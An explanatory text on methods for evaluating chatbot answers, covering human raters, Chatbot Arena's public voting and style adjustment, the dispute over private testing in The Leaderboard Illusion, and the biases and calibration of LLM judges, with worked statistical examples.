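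Part of the gap arises because people and the model were scoring different qualities, and newer models may do better. But raters also imply some of what they mean in their comments on chatbot answers. When Bruno wrote "Nine causes is too many. It's the chain", he was complaining about length and implying that the long answer made the diagnosis hard to find. A coder that reads literally would record only the complaint about length.

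Researchers can check a model by having two people code a random sample of the comments before they see the model's codes. Agreement between two models is a weaker check, because both may make the same mistake. The human check should cover comments about each chatbot separately. Suppose raters made 50 complaints about each chatbot, and the model missed 10% of those about chatbot A and 40% of those about chatbot B. The count would be 45 complaints about A and 30 about B, so B would seem to have the better answers.

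## Public voting and language models as raters

Expert judgements are slow to collect. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, so 1,156 comparisons at that pace would take about 41 hours. Researchers who need many more judgements can use public votes or an LLM judge instead.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing language models. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, which is calculated with a Bradley-Terry model. After each vote the site draws a new pair of models.

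The site began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Arena reported at the time that it had more than five million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

Arena's users ask questions they care about, and they know what they wanted from the answer. But each question normally has only one rater, the person who wrote it, so nobody can calculate inter-rater reliability or tell an unusual preference from a mistake. The blinding may also weaken over time, because regular users see both models' names after every vote and can gradually learn how each model writes. Raters in most expert studies never find out which system wrote each answer.

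Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes and be publicly available before it appears in the ranking. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test or withhold the score. Companies can test unreleased models under code names, but every comparison must include at least one public model. Under the rules dated April 30, 2026, Arena could show new and leading models more often than others. It reweights the votes so that frequent appearances don't raise a model's score.

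### How Arena adjusts for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, published a ranking that adjusted for an answer's length and how many headings, bold phrases and list items it contained. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. On hard questions, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

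The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form:

odds that A beats B = (A's strength / B's strength) × style effect

The computer estimates the models' strengths and the effect of style together from all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, giving it odds of 1.5, and its longer, more heavily formatted answers multiply its odds by 1.25. The ratio of their strengths is then 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so A would win about 54.5% of comparisons if both models wrote in the same style.

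Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also be better. The correction can therefore remove a real advantage, as can any adjustment for length. Arena publishes its rankings for text, images that users upload, web search and documents with and without the adjustment, so readers can see its effect.

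Another public voting system, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for loading time. Expert studies avoid the need for this adjustment by collecting all the answers beforehand.

### How far users agree with experts

Users and experts can agree when one source is clearly better. In the studies of medical questions from Reddit, online participants rated the chatbot's answers above the physicians', as health professionals had.

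Factual errors are harder for the public to judge. Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Over Substance* reports that rating each quality separately significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly of accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The workers may therefore have overlooked the errors, not just considered them unimportant. They were not Arena users, who might know more about the questions they choose to ask, but people often ask chatbots about things they cannot check.

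A model can also do well with users because its developer tuned it to their preferences. In April 2025, Meta's "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick competed on the site. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the site's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the publicly downloadable version to the site.

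### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing had distorted the ranking. They analysed two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. A few companies had been able to test several variants of a model before release and publish only the score they liked. One company tested 27 private variants.

The team had a stake in the matter because it had entered its own model, Aya Expanse. In a passage that Willison quotes, the team reports noticing that the site showed Aya Expanse less often than companies' closed models. It asked why in November 2024 and learned about the private tests.

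Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score probably also benefited most from chance. After 1,000 votes, a third of them ties, a score has a standard error of roughly 9 points on Arena's Elo scale. The best of 27 equal variants would on average score about 18 points, or two standard errors, too high. Its score would then imply a win rate of about 52.6% against an equally good model.

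In its reply, Arena put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. The same arithmetic gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 5 points, and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so the inflation is 11 or 12 points.

Newer votes reduce the error but do not remove it unless Arena drops the old ones. If a company picked the highest-scoring of 27 variants after 1,000 votes each, and that variant then received 2,000 more, its combined score would still be about 6 points too high on average.

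Arena also disputed the paper's suggestion that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. A gain that large would require variants that really differed in popularity, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is then good. But the winner is the variant Arena's users like best, which may not be the most accurate, and new votes from the same kinds of users would not show whether it is.

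The paper put the share of open models at 8.8% and Arena put it at 40.9%, mainly because Arena included models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The paper also reported that one model, submitted twice, scored 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the error margins, of about 20 to 27 points, overlapped. They do, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained 15 points by luck. The reported 112% gain from training on Arena's data was measured on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge, so it does not show how much a score on the live site would rise.

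Arena denied favouring large companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Its current rules explicitly allow companies to test several variants privately. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The scores of variants that a company never releases remain private.

### Three models repeat the physicians' task

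Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that their physicians had compared, again in random order and without names. The instructions told each model to judge as an expert American physician. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the four systems with the physicians', using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones:

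tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by a third. The published figures are averages over five qualities, which makes 30 pairs in total. If there were no ties, they correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
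| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of all three | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Gemini's lead over Claude depends on three pairs. A random ranking of four systems has a tau of at least 0.333 more than a third of the time. Averaging over five qualities helps only a little, because a judge who likes an answer overall tends to favour it on all five.

The physicians' own order was also uncertain. Their win differences for accuracy were −1.5 points for Claude and −2.1 for Gemini, so another group of physicians could easily have reversed the two. A judge that ranked them in the opposite order would lose a third of a point for accuracy without having made a clear mistake.

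Feng and colleagues report that the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system. But GPT-5.5 and the panel cannot have ranked it first on every quality. OpenEvidence is in half of the pairs, so doing that would have put at least 15 pairs in the right order, and both had fewer. Win differences were also larger with the models than with the physicians. Using a panel does not cancel out preferences its members share, and one member with extreme verdicts can outweigh two moderate ones.

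### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than neutral raters do. It was strongest in GPT-5.5, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians had ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities. A preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons.

Removing names does not prevent a model from favouring its own answers. It may recognise its own phrasing, or it may prefer the kind of answer it would write, even without recognising it as its own. The safest remedy is to exclude models from judging their own answers, but this can leave few judges. In a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, only Claude could judge a comparison between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

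In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared models' ratings with 20 sets of human ratings and found that all the models agreed with people more closely about human-written text than about machine-written text. The researchers suggest that this reflects a bias towards models' own output, but the two kinds of text also came from different tasks.

### Swapping the order

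LLM judges can also have position bias. Swapping the order of the answers and asking again works better with models than with people, who may remember their first verdict. If the two verdicts conflict, researchers can record a tie or average them.

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, did this with 30 pairs of short stories. One person judged each pair, and so did an LLM judge:

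| | Following the instructions | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model and person favoured the same side | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.544 | 0.078 |
| Model's verdict held after the swap | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Swapping the order of the answers changed the model's verdict in seven of the 30 pairs for instructions and five for quality. Asking the model to record evidence before choosing did not help; its verdicts then held in 70% and 80% of pairs, respectively. The model was slightly more consistent about quality, but it hardly agreed with the human readers about it. Swapping can reveal position bias, but a verdict that stays the same may still be a poor one. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 pairs.

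Swapping can also produce many ties. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, had models debate each of 25 topics twice, swapping sides and speaking order. A model won a topic only if GPT-4, the judge, favoured it both times. Llama-2-70b beat the smaller Llama-2-13b on seven topics and lost none, but the other 18 were ties.

### Why human agreement is an imperfect ceiling

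A model can agree with people more closely than people agree with one another, although researchers often treat agreement between people as the best a model could achieve. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.27, roughly the reliability of one specialist in the diabetes study. If a model's scores matched the true quality of every answer, they would correlate with either rater's scores at √0.27, or 0.52, because only the rater's scores would contain random error.

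Bavaresco and colleagues estimated the ceiling by comparing single raters with all raters' combined ratings. GPT-4o reached 0.78 for recipes, above the ceiling of 0.65, but only 0.26 for conversations about assigned topics, where the ceiling was 0.56.

A low score can also reflect noise in the human ratings. In the creative-writing study, each pair in the table had only one human judge. In a separate part, three readers scored 100 stories, and their Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. Automated scores still correlated with the readers' averages at 0.44 to 0.63, so the kappa of 0.078 probably understates what LLM judges can detect.

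High agreement can mislead too, since people and models may share a bias. Feng and colleagues found the closest agreement on completeness, where people and models both tended to prefer longer answers. Agreement also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the data that Bavaresco and colleagues collected, all 11 models matched non-experts' scores better than experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative.

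### The same order but different scores

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap, used GPT-4o-mini to grade documents that 388 employees had written with AI. Eight trained people graded a sample without seeing the model's scores. Both the model and the human graders scored documents one at a time, not in pairs.

| | Plan for adopting AI (maximum 22) | Reply to concerns about AI (maximum 20) |
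|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| People's average | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Rank correlation | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The model gave much higher scores than people did, but ranked the plans in a similar order. Inflated scores do little harm in a comparison of two groups if the inflation is equal for both. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in inflation between their groups, although a sample of 61 documents could miss a moderate one. Inflation does more harm near the top of a scale. The model gave 68% of the replies full marks, so its scores could not distinguish between those replies.

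The model also tended to give longer plans higher scores, with a correlation of 0.65 between score and word count. One group's plans scored 4.96 points lower than the other's, but adjusting for length reduced the gap to 3.34.

A second model, GPT-4o, agreed closely with GPT-4o-mini (an ICC of 0.92), but the ICC was only 0.56 between model and people and 0.47 among the human graders. Checking one model against another would therefore have overstated how well the model agreed with people. Farach and colleagues also report negative weighted kappas between the model and individual people, as low as −0.41 for the plans. These values are hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.79 and may result from a calculation error.

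### The case for LLM judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to compare every pair of systems on thousands of questions, with the answers shown in both orders. They do best when the systems differ widely or the criterion is clear. The debates' ranking of nine models, from Llama-2-7b to GPT-4, nearly matched Chatbot Arena's, with three of the 36 pairs reversed. Three students who read 50 of the debates agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81.3% of the time. Bavaresco and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.84 on one test of whether answers followed instructions, but 0.01 on medical safety.

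Most of this evidence comes from older models. Newer ones may judge better, as some did in JudgmentBench, although length complicates that result. Feng and colleagues tested recent models but kept their reasoning to a minimum, so the results may understate what they can do.

The main objection is that collecting more judgements makes the result more precise but does not correct a bias the raters share. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety or knowledge.

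### Calibrating a judge on a small human sample

Researchers can use a few human judgements to correct many automatic ones. The simplest method has people judge a random sample of the pairs that the model has judged:

corrected result = model's result on all pairs + (people's result − model's result on the sample)

Suppose a model judges 5,000 pairs and gives chatbot A a win difference of 30 points. People also judge 200 of those pairs. On those 200, A's win difference is 16 points by the people's ratings and 28 by the model's. The corrected win difference is 30 + (16 − 28), or 18 points.

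The model's votes help more when they correlate more strongly with people's votes. With the variance from the earlier examples, an estimate from the 200 human votes alone has a standard error of 6 points. If the correlation between human and model votes is 0.8, the correction reduces this to about 4. A correlation of 0.5 gives no gain, and at 0.1 the standard error rises to about 8, so it would be better to ignore the model. More refined versions of the correction avoid this loss by giving the model's votes less weight when the correlation is weak.

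Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct individual verdicts instead. Their method, Bridge, has three steps:

1. Obtain the model's probability for each verdict (A wins, tie or B wins), either directly or by asking it many times.
2. Convert the probabilities into a single score for how strongly the model favours one answer.
3. Use a small set of human votes to estimate how that score translates into the probability of each human verdict.

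Bridge was tested on six LLM judges with 20 to 320 human labels, using votes from Chatbot Arena and a set of absolute ratings. The corrected verdicts matched people's better than the raw ones did, and their probabilities were more realistic. An ordinary logistic regression also improved on the raw verdicts, and Bridge clearly outperformed it only on the absolute ratings.

Bridge can also estimate which features people and models value differently. On Arena's questions, all six judges gave less credit than users did for length and for creative, engaging writing, and more for bold text. LLM judges may therefore favour long answers, but less than the public does. Calibrating them on Arena's votes would make them reward length more, which improves their agreement with users but may not improve their judgement of quality. For medical answers, the sample of human ratings should come from suitable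 specialists. Researchers also need a new sample when they change the judge or the task, and Bavaresco and colleagues warn that companies can retrain or withdraw their models at any time.
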